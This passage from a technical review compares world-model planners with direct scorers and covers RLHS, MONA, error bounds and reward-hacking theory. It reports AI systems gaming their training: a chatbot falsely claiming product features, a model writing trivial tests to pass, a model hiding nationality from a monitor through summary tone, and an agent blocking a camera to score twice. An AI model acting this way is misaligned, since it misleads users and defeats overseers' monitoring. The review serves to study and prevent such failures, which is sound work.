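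A planner could exploit some of these preferences. Users liked plans with fewer steps and fewer words, and in trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question. These surface features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences, but at most 5% of the variation in helpfulness. A program trained to win users' approval could therefore learn to write short plans that repeat the question's words, whether or not the plans help. Balepur and colleagues measured the error in people's ratings, but they didn't train such a program to see how much it would exploit that error.

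The figures also understate how well people judge plans. The researchers had checked the plans' quality, so most pairs contained two reasonable plans. Few users chose the plainly wrong plans that the study included as attention checks. Only about seven people on average tried each plan, so the measure of helpfulness is noisy, which pulls every figure in the table toward 50%.

### Showing raters what would happen

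If raters predict badly, one solution is to show them the outcome before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated outcomes in *RLHS*, and called the method *hindsight simulation*. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers looking for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them.

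A larger language model played the shopper and rated the chatbots. In ordinary training, it rated them right after the conversation and the purchase decision. In hindsight training, a world model first showed it whether the purchased product had the required feature. True utility was −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any product with the feature divided by the price paid.

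| Training of the smaller chatbot | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked, so shoppers were pleased but bought the wrong thing. With hindsight, the simulation revealed the bad purchase before the rating, so false claims no longer earned the chatbot better ratings.

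The last row shows that the world model doesn't have to be very accurate. Liang and colleagues explain that the world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot can't raise its rating by distorting the prediction. This works only if the world model doesn't receive the conversation as input. Otherwise, if the chatbot confidently lies that the television has 8K resolution, the world model might also predict the outcome as if that were true.

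Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test chatbots trained in both ways. Right after the conversation, satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 with ordinary training and 3.69 with hindsight training. Once people learned what they had bought, satisfaction fell to 2.65 with ordinary training but was 3.71 with hindsight training. True utility was −0.16 with ordinary training and 0.43 with hindsight training, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively.

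This method corrects the rater's prediction without changing the rater's values. That was enough in the shop, because the shopper's requirement was clear and correct. The method can't help with harm that appears after the simulation ends, or with an outcome that looks good to the rater but isn't.

### Rewarding each step for its foreseen merit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach and keep later outcomes out of the reward. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. MONA replaces this with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

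ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + γ · V(s′)

MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The agent never gets credit for later rewards, so it has no reason to prepare for them in ways the overseer wouldn't endorse. Withholding this credit also removes the term that spreads errors backward in Q-learning. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if the overseer understands the purpose of each step.

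In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned points for tests that were correct, even if they were too simple, and for passing its own tests. The feedback at each step was the same under ordinary training and MONA. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned fewer points, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

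In the second experiment, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never detected this. Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced the model's accuracy. With MONA, the swap made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

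The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's published data that an agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

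The MONA agent in that comparison had a perfect overseer. Heath replaced that overseer with a learned one that estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behavior or to cheating. With the best version, the agent also didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to discover the cheat. The result doesn't show whether a learned overseer would be safe with a more capable agent.

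### Hindsight against foresight

Farquhar and colleagues accept that the hindsight used in RLHS can help against flattery and other single-step tricks, which MONA doesn't prevent. But they warn that rewarding simulated outcomes can bring back tricks that take several steps.

They tested this with the loan applications. They replaced the overseer's forecast with a fixed copy of the model, which read each summary and made the decision. They then used the score of that decision as approval. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, because this led the fixed copy to make the decisions that scored well.

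A better forecaster could cause the same problem by accurately predicting an outcome that shouldn't be rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to forecast how well each summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the score comes from cheating.

The loan test doesn't test RLHS itself. Its fault was in how it scored decisions, and it had no raters who looked at the summary and the outcome together, as raters in RLHS do. RLHS prevents an agent from exploiting a rater's wrong expectations, while MONA prevents it from using several steps to exploit a flawed measure of success.

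The vault plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera shows how RLHS and MONA could each fail. In RLHS, raters will approve the plan if the simulation shows them only the camera footage, but reject it if they see the empty pedestal. In MONA, the overseer judges whether putting up a picture helps to protect the diamond, and can reject the plan without seeing any footage. But if the step is too complicated for the overseer to understand, its description could be as misleading as the picture.

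MONA therefore depends on the kind of judgment that was barely better than chance in Balepur and colleagues' study. If the overseer picks the slower of two sound plans, the agent only performs somewhat worse. A bigger problem is an overseer who can be fooled within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives approval. They advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

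This caution also rules out some good plans. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for then-current systems, because people could still detect and correct most cheating. They intended it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

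## What do the mathematical bounds say about which design is easier to exploit?

A mathematical bound puts an upper limit on the points a planner can lose because its values or predictions are wrong. It covers every task that meets its assumptions, whereas the MONA and RLHS experiments each tested a few programs on a few tasks. The bounds below use the largest error anywhere, so they hold even if a search finds the most overrated plan.

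### What a wrong value can cost

Suppose a value function is off by at most e points in any state, compared with the most that anyone could earn from there. A planner predicts one step ahead perfectly and takes the action with the best score, which is called acting *greedily*. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, give the limit on its loss, a result they credit to Singh and Yee:

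loss ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ)

The loss is the gap between the planner's total and the best possible total. The 2 appears because the value function can underrate the better option and overrate the worse one at the same time. Suppose e is 1 and the delivery robot reaches a junction where the left turn leads to a state worth 12 points and the right turn to one worth 10.1. The value function could rate them at 11 and 11.1, so the robot would turn right and lose 1.9 points.

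The loss at one junction can't exceed 2 points, but the robot can make a similar mistake at every later step. Adding up the discounted losses multiplies the loss at one step by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. With a value error of 1 point, the robot can lose up to 198 points in total.

A planner that uses a Q-function can score actions without separately predicting their consequences, and the same reasoning limits its loss to 2e/(1 − γ), which is 200 points when e = 1 and γ = 0.99. This bound applies to direct scorers that estimate future rewards, but not to reward models trained on people's choices, because there is no true total reward against which to measure the error in their scores.

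### Predicting H steps before applying the value

Sikchi and colleagues also derived a limit for hybrid planners:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) · [C + σ/2 + γ^H · e]

The value error e has the same weight, γ^H, as the learned value in the planner's score. The search error σ is the gap between the best available score and the score of the plan that the search found. C is the model-error term:

C = δ · [R · (sum of t · γ^t for t from 0 to H − 1) + H · γ^H · V]

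R is the largest one-step reward, and V is the highest value the value function can give. The model error δ is the largest share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states. For example, a model that gives the gate a 20% chance of being shut when the real chance is 50% has a δ of at least 0.3. The sum contains t because the model has had t chances to go wrong by step t.

The factor in front contains 1/(1 − γ^H), which equals 1 + γ^H + γ^(2H) + …, so the bound includes the loss from one plan once every H steps.

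The table shows how much each error can cost at γ = 0.99, with R = 1 and V = 100, the most that rewards of 1 can add up to:

| Steps predicted | Value error | Search error | Model error inside the brackets | Model error in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 e | 100 σ | 99 δ | 19,800 δ |
| 10 | 18.9 e | 10.5 σ | 947 δ | 19,800 δ |
| 50 | 3.1 e | 2.5 σ | 3,910 δ | 19,800 δ |
| 200 | 0.3 e | 1.2 σ | 8,574 δ | 19,800 δ |

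Predicting further ahead greatly reduces the effect of value errors. The model-error term inside the brackets grows, but the factor in front shrinks just as fast, so their product stays the same. If the value function has a lower maximum, the product grows. With V = 50, it rises from 9,900 δ at one step to about 12,100 δ at 50 steps.

Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, found the same pattern in tasks of a fixed length. In a 100-step task, an error of e in each update of the values can eventually reduce the reward per attempt by 200 e if the planner looks one step ahead, but by only 4 e if it looks 50 steps ahead. An error of δ in the world model can reduce the reward by up to 19,800 δ however far ahead the planner looks, because their planner also uses the model to calculate its values.

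These limits allow a rough comparison of the two designs. Suppose the Q-function and the value function are each off by up to 0.1 points, in a task where the best possible total is 100. The direct scorer can lose up to 20 points. A planner that predicts 50 steps and searches perfectly can lose up to 0.3 points from errors in its value function, plus 19,800 δ points from errors in its world model, where δ is the largest share of probability the model misplaces at any step. The planner's limit is lower than the direct scorer's only if δ is below about 0.001, or 0.1%.

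With an exact world model, the model-error term disappears and looking ahead can only lower the bound on loss, which fits KataGo's gains from more search. But the bound can't predict the decline that longer searches caused on Wall, because more search only reduces σ, which lowers the bound even if the actual loss rises.

In *Look Before Leap*, Liu and Liu (2025) compared different lookaheads on a simulated walker, a robot hand and an Atari game. A moderate lookahead did better than both a single step and a lookahead ten times as long. They chose the moderate lookahead by trying several lengths, which gave it an advantage, but the result fits a trade-off between value errors and prediction errors.

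The bound is much looser for methods such as TD-MPC2, whose value function estimates the total reward its own policy would get rather than the best possible total. Lin and colleagues prove a version for this case that multiplies the value error by an extra factor of (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)², or about 19,800 at γ = 0.99. Even with 50 predicted steps, the value error is then multiplied by about 61,000 instead of 3.

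### Why prediction errors grow with the square of the horizon

The 19,800 comes from the way prediction errors build up. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the gap between the total that a world model predicts for a policy and the total the policy really earns. If the planner knows the rewards exactly and they lie between 0 and 1, the lemma is:

gap ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)² = h(h − 1)δ

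Here h = 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps whose rewards matter. The limit grows with roughly the square of h because a prediction can go wrong at any of about h steps, and each mistake can affect the rewards of about h later steps. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.9 points at h = 10 and 99 points at h = 100.

A planner that picks the policy that scores highest under its world model can lose up to twice the gap, because the model may underestimate the policy that is actually best and overestimate the chosen one. At h = 100, this loss is up to 19,800 δ.

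For larger errors, the lemma gives impossible numbers. With δ = 0.05 and h = 100, it allows a gap of 495 points when no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof lets δ of the probability go wrong again at every step, until more than all of it has gone wrong. They keep track of how much of the prediction is still right, which gives:

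gap ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

This version allows a gap of up to 83 points in the same case, and up to 49.7 instead of 99 when δ = 0.01. They also prove that no smaller limit is possible. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step and has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step, but the world model predicts that it will never break. The model scores the machine at 100 points when it is really worth 50.3. That gap of 49.7 is the largest the limit allows, and it means that an error of 1% per step has roughly doubled the score.

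### Can an imperfect score always rank plans correctly?

A planner can misestimate every plan's total reward and still pick the best plan, as long as it ranks the plans correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) studies when an imperfect reward function, called a *proxy*, preserves the true ranking. It calls a proxy *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can increase the total proxy reward while decreasing the total true reward.

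In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It may score a better policy the same as a worse one, but never lower.

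That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans anything else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy gives them 0.6 and 0.5 points, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, meaning that for some policy in the set, any small enough change to its action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies meets this condition. On such a set, a proxy that never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same total reward.

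*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same idea to predictions, this time with a correct reward function and a world model that may be wrong. A world model is called *exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, it predicts a higher total reward for the one that actually earns less. The main theorem is that, on the same large sets of policies, every imperfect world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or all policies are equally good in either the model or reality.

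The proof relies on gradients. Suppose the delivery robot takes the park route with probability p in the morning and q in the evening. In reality, raising p by 0.1 adds 0.2 points and raising q by 0.1 adds 0.1, but the world model swaps these two numbers. If the robot raises p by 0.1 and lowers q by 0.1, it gains 0.1 points in reality, while the model predicts a loss of 0.1. The model therefore scores the old policy higher even though the new one is better.

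Such a change exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. If they point the same way throughout some small region of policies, the proof uses the fact that a policy's total is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. For functions of this kind, the agreement extends from the small region to all policies, so the world model's ranking of policies matches their real ranking.

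Avoiding bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose total is within any fixed distance of the best. It applies to nearly deterministic policies too.

The gradient step in this theorem requires only smooth scores, so a smooth direct scorer also ranks some pair of plans wrongly if its gradient points in a different direction from the true one. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer direct scoring.

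The theorem proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that a planner will find it. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about reward hacking with the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, even if its reward function would underrate that policy. They also cite experiments in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Tian and colleagues reported adversarial rates from 0% to 68% for learned world models.

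Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by the result of optimization. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders therefore don't count if no optimizer reaches them.

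### The safe horizon

Two plans ranked in the wrong order may also differ too little for the mistake to matter. If the world model in the park example put the morning effect at 0.199 points instead of 0.2 and had the evening effect exactly right, it would still reverse some pairs. For example, raising p by 0.1 and lowering q by 0.1995 would gain 0.0005 points, but the model would predict a loss of 0.0005.

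*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance, ε. A reversal now counts only if the model prefers one policy by more than ε points while reality prefers the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the *safe horizon*:

safe horizon = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps.

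The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's limit. At h = 11, the predicted total for any policy is off by at most 11 − 11/1.1 = 1 point. If one policy were predicted to beat another by more than 1 point but was actually worse by more than 1 point, the errors in their totals would add up to more than 2 points. That is impossible because each error is at most 1 point.

The limit can't be raised. Suppose one action safely earns 1 point per step, while another earns the same but has a 1% chance per step of ending all rewards, and the world model has the two switched. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing the safe action is really worth 11 points and always choosing the risky one is worth 10, but the model predicts 10 for the safe action and 11 for the risky one. At any longer horizon, the values of the two actions differ by more than 1 point, both in reality and in the model's predictions.

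Extending the safe horizon takes a much more accurate model. With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001, a hundredfold cut in error, extends the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101, or only about nine times as long.

The safe horizon limits the discount factor, not the number of steps a planner predicts. A designer can stay within this limit by discounting later rewards more heavily, but then the guarantee covers only reward totals calculated with that heavier discount.

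The error measure also treats every wrong state as equally wrong. If a world model predicts a single next state and misses by a millimeter, all of its probability is on the wrong state, so δ is 1 and, with ε = 1, the safe horizon is two steps. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and uses the largest error in any of them, so it gives little reassurance about planners like those on Wall, which predict positions and visual features.

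### Rewriting wrong predictions as wrong rewards

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that a wrong reward function could have caused any reversal that a wrong world model causes. Suppose the street is better, but a faulty forecast makes the robot prefer the park. A robot with a perfect world model would make the same mistake if its reward for each action in each state were how often the park policy takes that action there, minus how often the street policy does.

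The new reward function is guaranteed to reproduce this one reversal, but it may not match the rest of the faulty model's ranking. Even so, an engineer can't tell from one wrong ranking whether the predictions or the values caused it.

Wrong rewards can produce some failures that wrong predictions can't. Suppose the true reward gives 1 point for each press of a red button, but a proxy rewards presses of a blue button instead. Under the proxy, always pressing blue scores higher than always pressing red. No world model could cause this reversal under the true reward, because the true total depends only on which button the robot presses, not on what happens next.

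The comparison is different when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward, some proxy ranks the policies differently without reversing the order of any two. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is an example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small missing condition, that the policies must not all differ from one another in the same way. The proof shows only that a safe proxy exists, so the one a designer writes may still be hackable, like the proxy that rewards only the attic.

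World models have no matching guarantee that a safe model with a different ranking exists. The paper's counterexample has three policies: one earns a point at every step in any world, one never earns anything, and the third's total always falls in between. Every possible world model ranks these policies correctly, so no safe model can rank them differently, but the planner is in no danger in this example.

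A finite list of plans can make a world model safe in another way. If the true totals of any two plans differ by more than twice the largest error in a predicted total, the model will rank them correctly. The robot will choose correctly between routes worth 13 and 10 points if each predicted total is off by at most 1.

### Is the world easier to learn than the scores?

The bounds take the sizes of the errors as given. Which design has smaller errors depends partly on whether the world's rules are easier to learn than the scores of actions.

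In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) construct a family of tasks in which a program that learns a world model needs a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the task's length. A program whose only information about each situation is the scores of its candidate Q-functions or policies needs a number that grows like 2 to the power of the length. For a 30-step task, 2^30 is about a billion. With far fewer attempts, such a program can fall short of the best total reward by more than half of the maximum.

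This result requires the correct world model to be among the candidate models. Sun and colleagues note that this can be a much stronger assumption than having the correct Q-function among the candidate Q-functions. A richer set of scoring functions can also reveal enough about the situation to avoid the problem.

In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) ask how large a network has to be. In their main example, the state is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. Each step deletes the first digit and moves the rest one place to the left. The program earns about 1 point whenever the first digit is 1. It can leave the digits alone or add a 1 at the h-th place, which earns it that point about h steps later if that place held a 0.

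The rule for the next state is simple, with a graph of at most three straight pieces for each action. But the best action depends on a digit far to the right in the number that represents the state, so it alternates as the state increases. The best policy has 2^(h+1) pieces, where h is the effective horizon, which comes to 2,048 pieces when h is 10. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of pieces must grow exponentially with h for any policy that earns at least 92% of the best total reward.

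Predicting k steps before applying a Q-function reduces the number of pieces that the Q-function needs by a factor of 2^k. At h = 10, a program that predicts five steps can act perfectly with a Q-function of 64 pieces. However, planning takes about 2^k times as long because the planner checks every sequence of k actions.

Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems whose rules had at most four pieces per action. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated rules with more ups and downs, 68.7% of the best policies had more than 1,000 pieces. On one of these problems, standard Q-learning failed to find a nearly optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million attempts. Adding a three-step prediction from a learned world model brought it close to the best total reward.

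A world model can also be more complex than a Q-function. If a delivery robot's camera faces a busy street, the model may have to predict every passing car, while the Q-function can ignore them. Dong and colleagues looked for realistic robot tasks in which a large network couldn't represent a good Q-function, and they found none. On the tasks they tested, adding predictions helped the robots learn from less data but gave no improvement once the Q-function had enough data.

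## Which design does better when both are tested on the same task?

Bounds don't show which design makes smaller errors in practice. To find out, researchers have to change only the method of evaluation. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, using a language model that plays text games.

The comparison used two games. In ALFWorld, the player reads descriptions of a house and does chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In ScienceWorld, the player does elementary science experiments. The player earns 1 point for finishing a task within 40 actions and 0 otherwise.

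The training method was based on PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a policy together with a *critic*, a state-value function. Since the only reward is 1 point for success, the critic's value for a state is its estimate of the chance of success from there. Gao, Zhang and colleagues added feedback about actions that the policy proposed but didn't take:

1. The policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
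2. An evaluator rates each different action among the four.
3. Training makes the top-rated action more likely and the others less likely. The change is larger if, in recent rounds, comparisons with a similar gap in ratings predicted real outcomes well.

The first of the two evaluators tested uses a world model to predict the text that would follow each action, and a critic then values the predicted next state. The second, called Q-PPO, is a learned Q-function that reads the history and the proposed action. After training, the policy plays without either evaluator.

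The full method, WM-PPO, also uses the values of the predicted states to train the critic. Q-PPO has no counterpart to this, so the fair comparison is with a version of WM-PPO that leaves it out. The table gives average success over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in parentheses:

| Evaluator of proposed actions | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% (70.1–88.7) | 40.8% (37.3–45.1) |
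| Learned Q-function (Q-PPO) | 84.4% (74.8–92.7) | 46.1% (41.5–51.8) |
| Critic on predicted next states | 88.4% (85.8–90.1) | 47.2% (44.0–48.9) |
| The same, plus critic training (WM-PPO) | 87.5% (86.5–88.3) | 52.9% (50.4–54.9) |

Predicting the next state did better on average, by 4.0 points on ALFWorld and 1.1 on ScienceWorld. The leads were only 0.8 and 1.0 points when the policy sampled its actions instead of always taking the most likely one. Q-PPO's best run also beat the best run of the fair comparison version in both games, so three runs of each are too few to show which is better. The prediction method's runs were more consistent, but it used about 70% to 80% more processor time per round.

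The full WM-PPO beat Q-PPO by 6.8 points on ScienceWorld. That lead may come partly from the extra training that WM-PPO's critic receives. A Q-function's average rating of the four actions could also serve as a training target for the critic, but Gao, Zhang and colleagues didn't test that version.

### Where predictions improved the ratings

During training, Gao, Zhang and colleagues also returned to earlier states, tried a different action, and played on to the end. If one action led to success and the other to failure, they could check which one the evaluator had rated higher.

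Late in ScienceWorld training, the critic with predicted next states rated the successful action higher in 72% of these pairs, and Q-PPO did so in 70%. When the two ratings were far apart, the figures were 85% and 76%. The two methods were not tested on identical pairs, because each method's pairs came from its own games.

The prediction method's advantage came from pairs that included a "focus" command, which commits the player to an answer and can end the task. On these pairs, the prediction method was right 84% of the time and Q-PPO 78%. On the other pairs, Q-PPO was slightly ahead, 58% to 55%.

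On ScienceWorld, prediction helped most when it made the critic's judgment unnecessary. The world model can often predict that a "focus" command will end the task, and whether it will end in success or failure. The action is then rated 1 or 0 without the critic. When the world model predicted an ending for one of the two actions, the preferred action was the successful one in 94.5% of pairs. When both actions left the task unfinished, the critic had to judge the predicted states, and the figure was only 55%.

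ALFWorld's text never indicates that a task has ended, so the critic has to evaluate every predicted state. In the second half of the main training period, the prediction method was still right in 68% of pairs whose ratings were far apart, compared with 57% for Q-PPO.

### Was the world model or the critic weaker?

A substitution test on ALFWorld helps to answer this. Gao, Zhang and colleagues took a partly trained policy and stopped training it. At each step it proposed four actions, and they compared ways of choosing among them over 274 games:

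| How the player chose | Success |
|---|---|
| Most frequently proposed action (majority vote) | 56.9% |
| Critic's value of next states predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic's value of next states predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's value of real next states | 70.4% |

Replacing the trained world model with the real game raised success by only 4.0 points, and errors in the predicted text may explain less than that. The real game also updates the list of available actions after each step, while the predicted states keep the old list. With real text and the old list, success was 65.3%, about the same as with predicted text.

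This is surprising because the world model exactly predicted only 26% of the observations that revealed new objects, compared with 99.7% of those that followed from what the player had already seen. Its guesses about hidden objects were still useful. For example, it could estimate whether the object the player needed was likely to be in a cabinet.

The critic made many more mistakes. To test it separately, Gao, Zhang and colleagues carried out different actions from the same state and played each one to the end three times. In 195 pairs, the two actions had different success rates. They gave the critic the real next states, so prediction errors couldn't affect its scores. It still ordered only 57% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

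Three attempts per action give only a rough success rate, so some of the critic's apparent mistakes were probably correct judgments. The critic was also more reliable when its two values were far apart, getting 71% right in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded all three times and the other never did, and the critic got 11 of these right. It could raise success by 13.5 points over majority vote, despite being barely better than chance on most pairs, because many choices hardly matter and it was usually right on the ones that did.

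The test therefore suggests that valuation was the weaker part, but it doesn't show how much a perfect critic would add. Measuring that would require choosing actions by their true chances of success, which could be estimated from repeated real games. Some of the remaining failures may have had another cause, such as all four proposed actions being bad.

### Did training exploit the evaluator?

Choosing the best of four actions one step ahead applies only modest search pressure. Gao, Zhang and colleagues didn't test larger sets, such as 40 or 400 actions, so the substitution test measures success but not resistance to exploitation.

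Training applies more pressure, because round after round it pushes the policy toward actions that the evaluator rates highly. Two safeguards limit the damage. Real outcomes keep retraining the world model and the critic, and comparisons that fail to predict real outcomes lose their influence. Gao, Zhang and colleagues removed each safeguard in a separate run on ScienceWorld:

- When they stopped updating the world model, the share of exact predictions fell from 81% to 68% as the policy reached new situations. Success ended at 38.7%, compared with an average of 47.2% for the same method with updates.
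- When they gave every comparison full influence, success ended at 44.0%, compared with 54.9% for the matching run of WM-PPO.

Exploitation would produce both results, but ordinary errors in unfamiliar states could too. Gao, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the policy moved toward overrated actions in particular. On ALFWorld, the run with the fixed world model was behind at first but reached 93.4% after further training, slightly above the 91.4% average when the model was updated. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also didn't remove the safeguards from Q-PPO, so we can't tell from these runs which evaluator is easier to exploit.

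### Chess, where one-step predictions are exact

In the chess study by Ruoss and colleagues, neither program makes prediction errors, so any difference between rating moves and rating the next position comes from what the networks learned.

The researchers compared small versions of the two networks, with 9 million parameters each:

| Test | Rating moves directly | Rating the next position |
|---|---|---|
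| Chess puzzles solved | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Agreement with Stockfish's best move | 63.0% | 58.5% |

The direct scorer performed better, but it also had far more training data. Each position has one value but roughly 30 legal moves to rate, so the same 10 million games supplied 15.3 billion move ratings and only about 530 million position ratings. When Ruoss and colleagues trained both networks on the same amount of data, they largely confirmed that the extra data had caused the gap.

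Which comparison is fairer depends on whether recorded games or labels are scarce. Rating moves gets more training examples out of each game, but that advantage mostly disappears when labels are scarce. Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each label, so labeling the moves took about 8,900 days of computing and labeling the positions took about 300.

Looking one move ahead with exact rules therefore gave little or no advantage by itself, consistent with the identity between Q-values and state values. Looking further ahead did help, as it did for KataGo but not on Wall. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament between chess programs, Leela Chess Zero's value network was rated 2418 without further search and 2858 with 400 simulated lines of play per move. AlphaZero's ratings were 1992 and 2470.

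All these figures measure strength in ordinary play and on puzzles. Unlike the researchers who attacked KataGo, Ruoss and colleagues didn't train an opponent to beat their network. They expected people to look for weaknesses, because the network would always choose the same move in the same position, so for online games they added some randomness to the first five moves to keep opponents from repeating a winning game.

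### Planning or value learning from recorded data

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a planner with five other offline learning methods in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. The methods learned from recordings of states and actions that contained no rewards.

Their planner, PLDM, learns a world model that predicts an internal description of the scene after each action. It searches for actions whose predicted results are close to the goal, and replans after every step. The other five methods train a policy to choose actions without predicting their results, usually with the help of a learned value function. One of the five, HILP, learns an internal map in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them.

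In the main task, an agent must get from one room to another through a door. Every method learned from 3 million recorded steps:

| Method | Success with good recordings | Success with no recorded trip through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM (planning) | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| The other four methods | 86.0% to 96.4% | 8.4% to 26.3% |

With plenty of good data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that good recordings help a policy more than a world model, because a policy can learn from the skilled behavior in them, while a world model only learns what each action does. The planner's advantages appeared when the data or the task changed:

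- With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM succeeded almost half the time, more often than any other method.
- When they tested the methods on mazes with new layouts, PLDM was the only one that succeeded reliably, even after training on just five mazes. All the methods had reached 100% when the maze stayed the same.
- When the task changed from reaching a target to escaping from a pursuer, Sobal and colleagues only had to reverse the sign of PLDM's cost. It escaped more successfully than HILP, which they adapted in a similar way. The other four methods can only head for a goal, so they couldn't attempt the new task.

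These results support the idea that separate predictions and values are easier to reuse. But the evaluator isn't the only difference between the methods, because PLDM searches at every step and the trained policies don't search. PLDM also took about 100 times as long to run, and the tasks were simple navigation problems.

Sobal and colleagues measured success but didn't vary the amount of search. Some of PLDM's failures in the two-room task could have come from the planner exploiting prediction errors. Checking this would require carrying out the plans from earlier rounds of the search, as Tian and colleagues later did.

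### Showing a judge the predicted outcomes

Robots can also use a general-purpose model as the judge. FOREWARN, the system in *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. To pick a robot's next movement on its own, such a model would have to predict what each possible movement would do and decide which result is best. FOREWARN instead uses a world model to predict the outcomes, and the vision-language model only judges them.

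The world model's predictions are lists of numbers, not pictures, so the vision-language model that judges them needs extra training to interpret them. This adds another possible source of error, because the judge can misinterpret a correct prediction and make a bad choice. FOREWARN only filters proposed movements and doesn't adjust them to raise the judge's rating, so its search for highly rated movements is limited. Success in that setting wouldn't show how reliable the judge would be under a stronger search.

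In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the same judge with and without predicted outcomes. The judge, Jev, is a model that returns a probability for each option on a list without writing out its reasoning. In one condition, Jev worked alone as a direct scorer. In the other, ordinary code ran every available command in a copy of the game and gave Jev the results.

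They tested Jev on 134 ALFWorld games:

| What chose the command | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Jev alone | 42 |
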